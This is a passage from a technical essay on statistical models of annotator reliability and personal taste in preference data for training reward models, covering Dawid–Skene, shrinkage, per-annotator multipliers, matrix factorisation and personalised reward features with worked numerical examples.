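| 0 of 2 | 0.00 | $-\infty$ | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 19 of 20 | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 95 of 100 | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.94 | 2.69 |

With raw estimates, a label from someone who got two out of two checks right would outweigh any number of other people's labels, and a label from someone who got both wrong would be treated as proof of the opposite answer. After shrinkage, the first person's label counts a little over twice as much as the second's. The second person's label still counts in favour of the answer they chose, because two mistakes are only weak evidence that someone is worse than a coin flip. In this population, about one annotator in 18 would miss both checks, and only 11% of those are worse than a coin flip.

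Shrinkage also changes the result for Ana. If we add the population's eight right and two wrong answers to each person's count in every round, the accuracies converge to 88%, 86% and 75%, and the probability that Ana is wrong where she disagrees with the other two rises from 21% to 71%. Twenty questions are too few to determine whether she is wrong, so the result depends on the population counts. I assumed those counts here, but a hierarchical model would estimate them from the whole pool of annotators.

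### Comparisons with majority vote

Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018) provide the most useful comparison of these methods in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*. They fitted six models to four datasets and checked the inferred answers against experts' answers.

Three of the datasets come from an earlier test of paid online workers, with ten labels on every item. One has 800 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, another has 462 about which of two events came first, and the third has 177 about which sense of a word a sentence uses. The fourth dataset, Phrase Detectives, comes from an online game in which players mark whether a phrase introduces something new or refers to something already mentioned. It has 43,161 labels on 5,892 items from 294 players. The median player gave 13 labels and the busiest gave 3,395.

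| Accuracy against expert answers | Sentence inference | Phrase Detectives | Event order | Word sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| One error table for everyone (complete pooling) | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Item difficulty only (partial pooling) | 0.89 | – | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dawid–Skene (no pooling) | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| MACE (no pooling) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
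| Hierarchical Dawid–Skene (partial pooling) | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Annotator ability and item difficulty (partial pooling) | 0.93 | – | 0.94 | 0.99 |

MACE is a model in which each annotator either knows the answer or picks a label from personal habit. The Phrase Detectives data were too sparse for the two models that include item difficulty.

On sentence inference, the two partially pooled models that include annotator ability were three percentage points more accurate than majority vote. Neither complete pooling nor partial pooling across items alone beat majority vote. The gains therefore come from letting annotators differ, and these accuracies hardly show whether pooling their error rates also helps. The benefit of pooling is clearer for predicting held-out labels. On word sense, where the median annotator gave 20 labels, the average log-probability of the held-out labels was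 −1.19 per item for ordinary Dawid–Skene, −0.75 for complete pooling and −0.63 for the hierarchical version (higher is better). Ordinary Dawid–Skene did worse than giving every annotator the same error table because its separate, unpooled tables fitted noise.

Phrase Detectives is the exception. The hierarchical model barely beat majority vote there and was five points behind ordinary Dawid–Skene. Paun and colleagues blame the population assumption, because a handful of skilled players gave most of the labels and many much weaker players gave the rest. This resembles what happened when Brown pooled pitchers with other baseball players. Paun and colleagues suggest using a population distribution with more than one peak, but they didn't test it.

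The same dataset shows why a full error table can be better than a single accuracy figure. Seven players who had confessed to spamming still had a median accuracy of 55%, because they almost always chose "new", the most common answer in the game. By accuracy alone, some spammers would look better than some of the players known to be good. The spammer whom Paun and colleagues examined chose "new" at least 92% of the time, whatever the true answer was. With an error table, a "new" label from this player multiplies the probability of every answer by nearly the same number, so it has almost no effect.

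Simple voting did as well as any model on event order and word sense. *Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks* (2019) also notes that majority vote can agree closely with the true answers on some language tasks. We should expect this when many competent people label each item. If everyone is right 80% of the time and errors are independent, a majority of three is right 90% of the time. A majority of nine is right 98% of the time, which leaves little to improve. With one label per item, as in much preference data, there are no other labels to correct a wrong one, and reliability only changes how much we trust the label.

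Dawid–Skene can also give good answers even when its assumptions about how errors arise are wrong. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* tested it on dentists' readings of X-rays for tooth decay and on sentence inference. In both, the test rejected Dawid–Skene but did not reject a model in which some items are harder than others. Annotators make more of their mistakes on the same hard items, so agreement is weaker evidence than the formula implies. Suppose annotators are right 95% of the time on half of the questions and 65% of the time on the rest. When three of them agree, they are wrong 3.7% of the time, but the formula gives 1.5% if it uses their average accuracy of 80%.

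### From right answers to reward gaps

The Bradley–Terry model already has a form of item difficulty, because a pair with a small reward gap is hard to judge. To add reliability, we can give each annotator a multiplier $s_j$ on the gap:

$$P_j(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s_j(r_A - r_B)}}$$

An annotator whose multiplier $s_j$ is 1 follows the ordinary model. An annotator with a multiplier of 0 chooses at random, one with a large multiplier nearly always chooses the better response, and one with a negative multiplier tends to choose the worse response, as a dishonest rater might. When the reward gap between two responses is close to zero, the information a label carries about that gap is proportional to $s_j^2$, so a label from an annotator with a multiplier of 0.5 carries a quarter as much information as a label from one with a multiplier of 1.

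As Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who can we trust?*, the 2013 crowdsourcing method Crowd-BT treats each annotator as a mixture of a skilled judge and a random one. The mixture and the multiplier give very different predictions when the gap is large. If an annotator picks the better response 62% of the time at a gap of 1, the multiplier predicts 95% at a gap of 6, while the mixture never predicts more than about 77%. The multiplier therefore suits annotators who struggle to see small differences, and the mixture suits those who sometimes click without reading.

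Modelling reliability has brought only small gains in recent tests. Qian and colleagues had eight language models compare summaries, then measured how well the combined rankings correlated with human scores. Using only the judges' choices, the correlation was 0.473 when all judges were treated equally and 0.484 with Crowd-BT. Using the probabilities the judges assigned, it was 0.494 when they were treated equally and 0.505 with a multiplier for each judge. Modelling reliability therefore added about 0.01 in both cases, even though every judge compared every pair and data was plentiful.

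Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, found even less benefit from giving each judge a multiplier when they predicted held-out comparisons in four datasets used to evaluate language models. The multiplier was no more accurate than the pooled Bradley–Terry model on three of them, to two decimal places, and scored 0.62 against 0.61 on the fourth. Their own model, which also lets judges disagree about particular items, scored 0.65 against 0.58 on one dataset and 0.76 against 0.70 on another. In these data, differences in what judges favour mattered more for prediction than differences in how sharply they judge.

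### The scale of the multipliers

The labels don't determine the multipliers and the rewards separately. If we double every reward and halve every multiplier, each product $s_j(r_A - r_B)$ stays the same, and so does every probability, so we need a convention to fix the scale. Yu and colleagues make the multipliers average 1. A hierarchical model can instead draw $\log s_j$ from a normal distribution centred on zero, which makes the typical multiplier 1 and rules out negative ones.

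The population distribution also keeps the multipliers from becoming extreme. Suppose the standard deviation of $\log s_j$ is 0.5 and an annotator has judged two pairs, each with a gap of 1. If they chose the better response both times, the unpooled estimate of their multiplier is infinite, but the most probable value with pooling is 1.15. If they chose the worse response both times, the most probable value with pooling is 0.77.

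No convention helps if annotators don't judge comparable pairs. Someone whose choices look random may be careless, or may have seen pairs in which the responses were about equally good. When several people judge the same pair, we can distinguish these explanations by looking at how the others chose. In PRISM, where people wrote their own prompts, we have to rely on the reward model to match similar pairs across the data. An error in the model's predicted gaps could then cause an error in our estimate of someone's reliability.

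### A multiplier that depends on context

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, model each annotator's multiplier as a weighted sum of contextual features instead of estimating a separate one for every annotator. In their PRISM application, these features are characteristics such as age, education, religion and familiarity with language models. They fix one of the weights at 1 to set the scale. Like Dawid–Skene, the algorithm alternates between two steps, adjusting the reward with the multipliers held fixed and then the multipliers with the reward held fixed. Each step has a single minimum, but the joint problem may not, and their proof of convergence requires a starting point close enough to the true values. They also derive confidence intervals for the rewards and use them in a cautious rule for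 selecting responses.

Liu, Lu and Sun fitted the model to 42,306 pairs from PRISM. Compared with a baseline group, being aged 55 to 64 raised the multiplier by 0.28, being somewhat familiar with language models by 0.20, living in the United States by 0.16 and never having married by 0.13. Fluent English raised it by only 0.01. They interpret these as differences in "rationality".

I doubt that interpretation. I see no obvious reason why marital status should matter more than fluency for how carefully someone compares two answers. A group would also get a high multiplier if its tastes were close to the shared reward, or if its members asked questions on which the responses differed clearly. The reported confidence intervals, about ±0.006 for the oldest group listed, are probably too narrow because the theory treats the pairs as independent. PRISM participants supplied about 28 pairs each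 on average, and pairs from the same prompt can share a response.

The model also doesn't do partial pooling in the sense used here, because two people with the same profile get the same multiplier, however differently they have answered. In the notation of the previous section, it estimates the group prediction $m_j$ and gives the person's own record no further weight. A hierarchical version would add an individual deviation for each annotator and shrink it toward zero. In their main text, Liu, Lu and Sun don't compare the model's accuracy on held-out preferences with ordinary Bradley–Terry's, so it is unclear how much the profiles help.

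### No separate group of bad annotators

People who run annotation projects often talk as if their job were to find the bad annotators and remove them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for a split between good and bad annotators in PluriHarms, where everyone rated the same prompts for harmfulness. They sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each person and theme, they divided the variance of the person's ratings within the theme by the variance expected from a random selection of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings within a theme are no more alike than their ratings in general.

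Most annotators' average ratio was below 1, and the averages formed a continuous spread with no separate cluster of bad annotators. Demographic and psychological characteristics explained almost none of this spread. The theme being rated mattered much more than who rated it. The variance was 0.036 between themes and 0.008 between annotators, with a residual variance of 0.026.

For data like these, a single-peaked population distribution is a reasonable prior, whether a beta distribution for accuracies or a normal distribution for log multipliers. Any cutoff for excluding annotators would be arbitrary, because those just above and just below it would be almost identical. Shrinkage should also be strong, because the variance between annotators is small. Ratings from one theme (at least five) would get a weight of only 0.008/(0.008 + 0.026), or 0.24. Because themes differ so much, it may be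 better to let each annotator's reliability vary by topic than to give each annotator one number.

I wouldn't assume every dataset has a single peak. Phrase Detectives, an online game, seems to have had two groups of players. Everyone in PluriHarms finished all 150 ratings, which probably kept out the kind of spammers found in online games. The ratio is also an imperfect measure of inconsistency, because prompts within a theme can differ in how harmful they are, and a discerning rater will rate them differently.

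Near-duplicate prompts provide more direct evidence. When two PluriHarms prompts asked for the same thing in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale in 17% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rephrased version. Only three such pairs were available, so the percentage is rough.

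The more inconsistent half of the annotators were also more lenient, rating prompts 13 points less harmful on average. The correlation between a person's ratio and mean rating was −0.65. Giving less weight to inconsistent people would therefore make the combined judgment stricter as well as less noisy. In simulations with five annotators per prompt, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues don't know whether a reward model trained on the stricter verdicts would be better.

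### When dissent counts as error

The main objection to all of these models is that they assume a shared answer, so someone who consistently disagrees with it looks unreliable. Yu and colleagues give an example with three answers to a coding question. A is correct but terse, B is polished but has a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. A coding expert ranks them A, B, C, while two general evaluators rank them B, A, C. No multiplier on the general ranking's scores can reproduce the expert's ranking, because a positive one would keep B above A and a negative one would put C first. The pooled probability that A beats B is 31%, and collecting more labels from the same three people only makes that estimate more precise.

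Multipliers can still help when judges have different areas of expertise. Yu and colleagues simulated six judges who were reliable only on mathematics and three who were reliable only on coding, and withheld the subject of each comparison from every method. In 50 runs, pooling never recovered the right ranking, multipliers recovered it 35 times, and the model with item-specific disagreement recovered it 48 times.

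Mistakes that most annotators share are harder to deal with. If most of them prefer longer answers regardless of content, the estimated shared reward will favour length, and annotators without that preference will look unreliable. Qian and colleagues concede that without some ground truth, no method can distinguish a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority. Outside information about what annotators can judge may help. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024) adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how well an annotator's feedback is expected to match their true preferences, given their knowledge. In a setting where annotators were likely to misjudge, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than those trained with existing methods.

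Defenders of reliability models can reply that the models are meant for tasks with a checkable answer, such as whether a tooth is decayed or whether one sentence follows from another. On these tasks, annotators who consistently disagree with the true answer are wrong, and a few questions with known answers can reveal when a minority is correct. I agree, but this limits how useful the models are for reward modelling, because a program can often supply the reward when an answer is easy to check. The best remaining uses are probably tasks that have a right answer but need an expert to find it, such as judging medical advice or checking a long factual report.

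Carelessness is a problem even when there is no right answer. Repeated questions can detect it without assuming that people agree, because someone with an unusual but stable view will answer the same way twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, and say a reliable individual estimate needs at least 15 to 20 repeats. At that rate, a PRISM participant with 46 ratings would have only two to four repeats, so their consistency score would need heavy shrinkage too. Repeats also fail to identify people who consistently apply a different standard. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and one who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive" could both pass every check and still disagree about most pairs.

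## Annotator taste and the evidence from recommender systems

Taste is an annotator's stable preference, such as a liking for short answers or a dislike of jokes. A preference is stable if the annotator would lean the same way tomorrow, and on other pairs that differ in the same respect. Reliability models compare everyone with one shared answer, so they count taste as error. Designers of recommender systems, which suggest films or products, assumed instead that a viewer who dislikes a popular film hasn't made a mistake. They also had to make predictions for users with very few ratings, so their results are a useful guide to what a few labels can reveal.

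### Offsets and vectors

The standard recommender model is matrix factorisation. It predicts user $i$'s rating of item $j$ as

$$\hat r_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + U_i \cdot V_j$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all ratings, $a_i$ is how far above or below $\mu$ user $i$ tends to rate, and $b_j$ is how far above or below $\mu$ people tend to rate item $j$. The vector $V_j$ is a short list of numbers describing the item's qualities, and $U_i$ lists how much the user likes each quality. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The fitting algorithm finds the numbers that best reproduce the ratings, without anyone deciding in advance what the qualities are.

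Suppose the average rating is 3.6 stars, a user rates 0.2 below average, and a film gets 0.4 above average. The offsets alone predict 3.8. If the user's vector is (0.8, −0.5) and the film's is (1.0, 0.2), their dot product adds 0.7, raising the prediction to 4.5. For a user with the same offset and the opposite vector, the prediction is 3.1.

The method became popular during the Netflix Prize, a competition launched in 2006 to predict film ratings. *A Comprehensive Review on Non-Neural Networks Collaborative Filtering Recommendation Systems* (2021) cites a website post by one contestant, Simon Funk, for the basic version and a 2008 paper by Mnih and Salakhutdinov for a probabilistic one.

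Minimising the squared error alone would fit a sparse user's few ratings almost perfectly and predict the rest badly. The usual remedy is to add a penalty on the size of each vector:

$$\sum_{i,j}(r_{ij}-\hat r_{ij})^2 + \lambda\sum_i \lVert U_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j \lVert V_j\rVert^2$$

This penalty is equivalent to a normal prior. If ratings are normally distributed around $\hat r_{ij}$ with variance $\sigma^2$, an error of $e$ contributes $e^2/2\sigma^2$ to the negative log-probability, apart from a constant. If each entry of $U_i$ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, an entry of $u$ contributes $u^2/2\tau^2$. Multiplying the sum of these contributions by $2\sigma^2$ gives the penalised error, with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$. *Bayesian Probabilistic Matrix Factorization* (Severinski and Salakhutdinov, 2014) states the same equivalence and adds penalties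 for the offsets, which work in the same way.

To see the shrinkage, take vectors with a single entry, hold the item vectors fixed, and let $e_{ij}$ be the part of each rating that the mean and the offsets don't explain. The best value for the user is then

$$\hat U_i = \frac{\sum_j V_j e_{ij}}{\sum_j V_j^2 + \lambda}$$

If every $V_j$ is 1, this is the average of the user's $n$ unexplained parts multiplied by $n/(n+\lambda)$, the same weight we derived for annotators' offsets. A user with no ratings has a vector of zero, so the model predicts each item's average. A user's rating of a film with $V_j$ near zero reveals almost nothing about this taste, however many people have rated the film.

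### Users with few ratings

The Netflix data were dense compared with preference labels. The average film had about 5,600 ratings and the average user had rated 208 films, according to *A Recommender System Based on a Double Feature Allocation Model* (2022). Severinski and Salakhutdinov tested matrix factorisation on film ratings from MovieLens and on ratings from Epinions, a consumer-review site. These two datasets differ widely in density. The errors below are root-mean-square errors in stars on held-out ratings.

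| | MovieLens | Epinions |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from the median user | 96 | 3 |
| Ratings of the median item | 104 | 1 |
| Error with offsets only | 0.9101 | 1.0460 |
| Error with offsets and vectors | 0.8452 | 1.0455 |
| Error after adding which items the user rated | 0.8407 | 1.0457 |

The vectors reduced the error by 7% on MovieLens and by less than 0.1% on Epinions. Sparse data weakened the vectors' effect twice, because the prediction multiplies a shrunken user vector by a shrunken item vector. If shrinkage leaves each at a quarter of its true length, the product is a sixteenth of what it should be. The offsets are easier to learn because each is a single number added directly to the prediction.

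Within MovieLens, the error was 0.90 for users with at most 25 ratings, 0.86 for those with 26 to 71, and 0.75 for those with 830 or more. Some of this difference may be because heavy raters are more predictable anyway.

On Epinions, the treatment of uncertainty mattered more than the taste vectors did. Choosing the single most probable value of every parameter gave an error of 1.121, while averaging over all plausible values, as full hierarchical Bayes does, gave 1.046. The comparison probably overstates the advantage of full Bayes a little, because Severinski and Salakhutdinov used one common penalty for the vectors in the simpler method but let full Bayes estimate the spreads from the data.

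The model in the last row of the table uses each user's choice of items to rate as evidence of taste. People who rate the same films tend to have similar tastes, so the model shifts a user's vector according to which items the user has rated, whatever the scores were. This helped slightly on MovieLens and not at all on Epinions.

### From films to model responses

Analyses of response ratings also need to separate generosity from taste. *PEARL* (2026), a study of personalisation, reports that people's average ratings of any one language model in PRISM have a standard deviation above 13 points, and treats this as proof that people evaluate the same output very differently. But differences in generosity alone have a standard deviation of about 11 points. PRISM participants also rated each model only about twice on average, and the mean of two ratings has noise of about 17 points. Together,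 generosity and noise would produce a spread of more than 13 points even if everyone had the same taste.

An annotator's generosity offset cancels when they choose between two responses, so taste is the only personal term left. The item offset $b_j$ serves as the shared reward.

Reward modelling has far fewer ratings per item than film recommendation. When thousands of people have rated a film, its vector is almost known, so estimating a new user's vector is an ordinary regression. A language model's response is usually new, and only one to four people judge it. Matrix factorisation using only response identities would therefore do even worse than it does on Epinions.

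The other difference is self-selection. People mostly watch films they expect to like, so a film's ratings overstate how much everyone else would enjoy it, and a person's choice of films is a clue to their taste. Annotators give no such clue when a developer assigns the pairs they judge. PRISM is closer to the film case because its participants wrote their own prompts.

### Reward features

A reward model has something that matrix factorisation lacks, which is the text of the response. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use it to compute the item vector. They replace the reward model's single output with $d$ outputs, called reward features, and give each person $h$ a vector of $d$ weights:

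$$r_h(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^d w_{h,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

Here $\phi_k(x,y)$ is the $k$-th feature of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Training fits the network and one weight vector per annotator at the same time, using everyone's labels. For a new person, the developer freezes the network and fits only $w_h$, using logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features, which is quick and reliable.

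If there are more weights than labels, many weight vectors will fit the labels perfectly, so which one is chosen depends on a penalty or on where the fitting starts. Penalizing distance from the population's average weights would make the method a form of partial pooling, in which a new person's weights start at that average instead of at zero.

Barreto and colleagues tested this with simulated raters to control how much the raters disagreed. They computed 13 properties of each response, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and assigned each rater a like or dislike for each one. They did not give the reward model these properties, so it had to learn its own features from the raters' choices. With ten labels from each of 500 new raters, a model with 32 features correctly predicted about 70% of their choices. Accuracy was good at 30 labels per rater and rose only slightly with more.

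Adapting the last layer of an ordinary reward model with the same ten labels gave no improvement over leaving it unadapted, probably because pooled training discards the features people disagree about. If half the annotators like length and half dislike it, representing length does not help a single reward model fit the pooled labels, and reweighting the model's features later cannot recover length if it was never represented.

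Barreto and colleagues also used other developers' reward models, trained on human preferences, as simulated raters. In most cases their method matched or clearly beat the alternatives. They had removed the pairs on which at most two raters disagreed with the majority, so the advantage would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs.

### Adapting from examples in the prompt

In-context adaptation skips the fitting step. The developer puts a person's past choices into a language model's prompt and asks it to predict the next one. When Barreto and colleagues tried this with ten examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance. Both models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. The task also put them at a disadvantage because it based choices on adverb counts. Few real people choose answers that way, so general knowledge of human preferences doesn't help a model guess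 the rule.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) argues that the difficulty is fundamental when the examples are binary choices. It analyses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with a single simplified attention layer. This model multiplies each label by the feature difference, averages the results, and applies a fixed linear map to the average. Suppose there is one feature and the responses always differ by 1. The average is 0.46 for a person with a weight of 1 and 0.91 for a person with a weight of 3. A linear map that recovers the first weight correctly turns 0.91 into 1.96, so the predicted preference is 88% when it should be 95%. More examples don't remove this error.

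Sun and colleagues remove this limitation by adding response times, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. But their proof covers only a simplified network, so it doesn't support their conclusion that more expressive transformers must also fail. Logistic regression recovers a person's weights from enough varied binary choices, so the labels contain the information even if this network can't extract it.

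### How many labels a person needs

*EXACT* (2026) tested a separate reward model for each person on PRISM, with about 20 pairs per person. Each personal model was a small set of adjustments to a pretrained network. Their accuracy was 55%, 59% and 50% with three different base models, compared with 50% for guessing.

Methods that share most of what they learn need far fewer labels. *P-GenRM* (2026), a personalised reward model, predicted real users' choices between chatbot answers with the following accuracy.

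| Preference pairs per person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% |
| 2 | 64.6% |
| 3 | 72.7% |
| 4 | 72.5% |

*P-GenRM* uses three pairs, on the grounds that three are the minimum for seeing a consistent pattern. The levelling-off has other possible explanations. Each figure is uncertain by about two points, which could hide a small gain from the fourth pair. Noise also limits how accurate predictions can be. If every pair had a reward gap of 1, even someone who knew the rewards exactly would predict only 73% of the choices. Barreto and colleagues used simulated raters who never contradicted themselves, so their 70% is much further below the highest achievable accuracy.

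A good population model matters most when each annotator has given very few labels. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) compares two methods that fit personal weights on shared features with one that infers a probability distribution over the weights. The two that fit weights improved steadily with more labels. The one that infers a distribution was the most accurate of the three and already did well with one label.

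Some benchmarks are easier than the real problem. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses a dataset of Reddit summaries in which 40 annotators labelled about 3,750 pairs each. It cuts this to 100 or 150 pairs for people in the training set and 50 for new people, which is still several times what a typical annotator provides. Predicting held-out labels more accurately also may not make users more satisfied. In PRISM-X, for example, personal profiles added little over pooling.

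### Where the prior comes from

A developer with many annotators can learn the prior from them by estimating the average weight vector and how the weights vary and correlate across people. Because of the correlations, a label about one taste can also improve the estimate of another. Suppose a liking for detail and a liking for worked examples both have mean 0 and variance 1 in the population, with a correlation of 0.6. If we learn that someone's liking for detail is 2, our best guess of their liking for worked examples becomes 1.2, and the variance around that guess is 0.64, down from 1.

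If no population data exist, a language model may be able to supply a prior. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) uses a language model to estimate how a described person would trade one thing for another, such as how much a commuter would pay to save an hour of travel. A formula converts these estimates into the average weights of a prior, and Bayesian updating then revises the prior as the person makes choices. The table shows how well each prior predicted people's choices before it was updated on any of them. The population prior came from about 280 to 1,200 other respondents to the same survey.

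| Choices about | Uninformed prior | Language model's prior | Population prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 26% | 63% | 70% |
| Trips in London | 22% | 62% | 78% |
| Cars, United States | 34% | 52% | 64% |
| Cars, China | 36% | 44% | 50% |
| Electric or petrol car | 49% | 54% | 66% |
| Beer | 35% | 48% | 54% |
| Credit cards | 51% | 63% | 75% |

The language model's prior beat the uninformed prior on every dataset, though the two largest gains are inflated because the uninformed prior did worse than guessing on both travel datasets. The population prior was another 6 to 16 points better than the language model's. When Arcanjo and colleagues fitted population priors to small samples, they needed between about 6 and 40 respondents, depending on the dataset, to match the language model's log-loss.

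Most of the benefit came from the language model's knowledge of the task, and leaving out the description of the person made little difference on most of the datasets. The language model was also badly overconfident. In the Swiss travel data, Arcanjo and colleagues had to widen its stated ranges about sixteenfold before the prior updated on new choices at a reasonable speed, so they set the spread themselves.

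These are consumer and travel choices with a few known attributes, and a prior over the weights of learned reward features would be harder to put into words. Most preference datasets also have well over 40 annotators, so a learned prior should usually work better. An elicited prior seems most useful for a new kind of task, before any labels have been collected.

Another way to handle a new user is to ask well-chosen questions. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPE, which learns from complete profiles how preferences about style and explanation correlate. It then asks a new user five questions, choosing each one by how much the answer should reveal about the rest of the profile. Bose and colleagues scored the resulting responses on a scale where a generic response gets 0 and one written with full knowledge of the user's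 preferences gets 100.

| | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population average, no questions | 73 | 74 | 82 | 72 |
| Questioning learned by reinforcement learning | 71 | 76 | 71 | 55 |
| CAPE | 77 | 80 | 87 | 78 |

Complete pooling achieves most of the score without asking users anything, and CAPE's five questions add four to six points. Nearly all of that gain comes from the learned correlations. When Bose and colleagues removed them, scores stayed close to the population average however many questions they asked. Picking questions adaptively instead of at random saved about one question in six. The users were simulated and answered consistently, whereas real people often don't.

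### Ten labels and two explanations

Suppose an annotator judges ten pairs and disagrees with the majority on seven of them, choosing the shorter answer every time. On the other three pairs, the answers are equally long, and the annotator agrees with the majority.

A Dawid–Skene-style reliability model, with the Beta(8,2) prior from the previous section, estimates this person's accuracy as (8 + 3)/(10 + 10), or 0.55. The weight on their labels is $\log(0.55/0.45)$, or 0.20. A typical annotator with 80% accuracy has a weight of 1.39, so this person's labels have almost no influence by comparison.

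A taste model instead uses the logistic random-effects model from earlier, with $u$ as the annotator's liking for length. For two equally good responses one unit apart in length, the chance of picking the longer is $1/(1+e^{-u})$. Let $u$ vary across people as $N(1,1)$, so that the average person picks the longer response 73% of the time. The three pairs of equal length carry no information about $u$. After seven choices of the shorter response, the most probable value satisfies

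$$u = 1 - \frac{7}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The solution is about −0.95, which means a 72% chance of choosing the shorter response next time.

| | Reliability model | Taste model |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | accuracy 0.55 | liking for length −0.95 |
| Chance of the seven dissenting labels, before seeing them | 0.07% | 1.0% |
| Chance of choosing the shorter response when the majority prefers the longer | 45% | 72% |

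This annotator's labels are improbable under both models, but about 14 times as probable under the taste model as under the other. The models also make different predictions for pairs with unequal lengths, so labels on a few more of these pairs would help to decide between them.

The conclusion depends on the three pairs where the annotator agreed with the majority. If the majority had preferred the longer response on those pairs too, the annotator would have chosen the longer response three times out of ten. The estimate would then be −0.29, with a 57% chance of choosing the shorter response, and taste would be a much weaker explanation.

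It also matters that we thought of length before looking at the choices. If seven dissenting choices are random slips, the chance that all seven fall on the same side of a given feature is 1 in 64. The chance that this happens for at least one of 13 unrelated features is 18%. A hierarchical model gives some protection against such coincidences by estimating how much people vary on each feature and shrinking strongly on features where other annotators hardly differ.

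An annotator can have distinct tastes and also be careless, and a model can represent both by giving each annotator a weight vector for taste and a multiplier for consistency. But no such model can determine whether a stable preference deserves respect, because good and bad reasons can produce identical labels. A person may choose short answers because they are clearer, or because reading long ones is tedious and they don't notice that the short one lacks a safety warning.

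### What isolated choices cannot reveal

The taste model relied on ten labels from one person. If each person gives only one label, a dataset of any size can fail to show that tastes differ. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove this with a population in which half the people have a weight vector $\beta$ and the other half have $-\beta$. The probability that one type prefers A equals the probability that the other prefers B, so the population splits 50:50 on every pair. The split is the same if nobody has any preferences, or if people's weight vectors are normally distributed around zero with any variance, so $\tau^2$ can't be estimated from such data.

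A choice among three responses can break the tie. Suppose the responses have lengths 0, 1 and 2, and a person's liking for length, $u$, is 2 for half the people and −2 for the other half. Each person chooses a response with probability proportional to $e^{u \times \text{length}}$, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options.

| Share choosing | Shortest | Middle | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
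| Half like length, half dislike it | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Nobody has a preference | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The two types can be identified because few people choose the middle option. Chidambaram and colleagues use an existing econometrics theorem to show that if infinitely many people each make one choice among three options, their choices are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights. The theorem assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that those features vary enough across responses, and that people's tastes are unrelated to what they see. PRISM violates the last assumption because its participants write their own prompts.

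In practice the gain was modest. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated three personality types, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per person. A method that sorts people into types predicted the choices of the two opposite types with 52% and 55% accuracy when trained on pairs. With triples, accuracy was 58% for both. Training on plentiful data with the true types known gave 76% and 77%.

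The theoretical guarantees are also weaker without known features. The Plackett–Luce model describes a ranking as a series of choices, first the best option, then the best of the rest, and can give each type its own value for every option. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) proves that full rankings of four or more options are enough to distinguish two types. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) shows that the types cannot be recovered from partial rankings of a given length if there are too many types.

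Collecting several labels per person is a simpler way to detect differences in taste. In the population that is split over length, a person who judges two different pairs, each with a length difference of 1, has a 79% chance of choosing the longer response both times or the shorter response both times, compared with 50% if nobody had a length preference. Two labels per person are therefore enough to show that tastes vary, but estimating a particular person's taste takes more. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that recovering someone's full weight vector without a population prior takes at least as many varied pairs as there are weights.

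Asking people to judge the same pair twice requires no assumption about features. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that the disagreement rate between two people, minus the disagreement rate between one person's two answers, measures exactly the stable part of the disagreement. In the earlier example of a 70:30 split, two people disagree 42% of the time. The difference is zero if each person picks A 70% of the time, and 42 points if 70% of people always pick A and the rest always pick B.

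Saravanan and colleagues add a third possibility, that people have no preference and pick at random because they have to answer. Developers can distinguish this from ordinary noise by adding a "no preference" button, but not by repeating the question. The stable part runs from 0 to 1 on their scale, and a rough calculation suggests that measuring it to within 0.1 would take 400 repeats of a single pair. Guaranteeing that precision with their bound would take about 15,000. This is practical only if developers spread the repeats over many pairs and estimate an average.

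Without such data, even the average reward can be impossible to recover, as *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves for anonymous labels. Suppose 70% of people prefer A by a reward gap of 1 and 30% prefer B by a gap of 4. The average gap favours B by 0.5, but people choose A 52% of the time, so a pooled reward model will rank A slightly higher. A population in which everyone slightly prefers A would produce the same labels.

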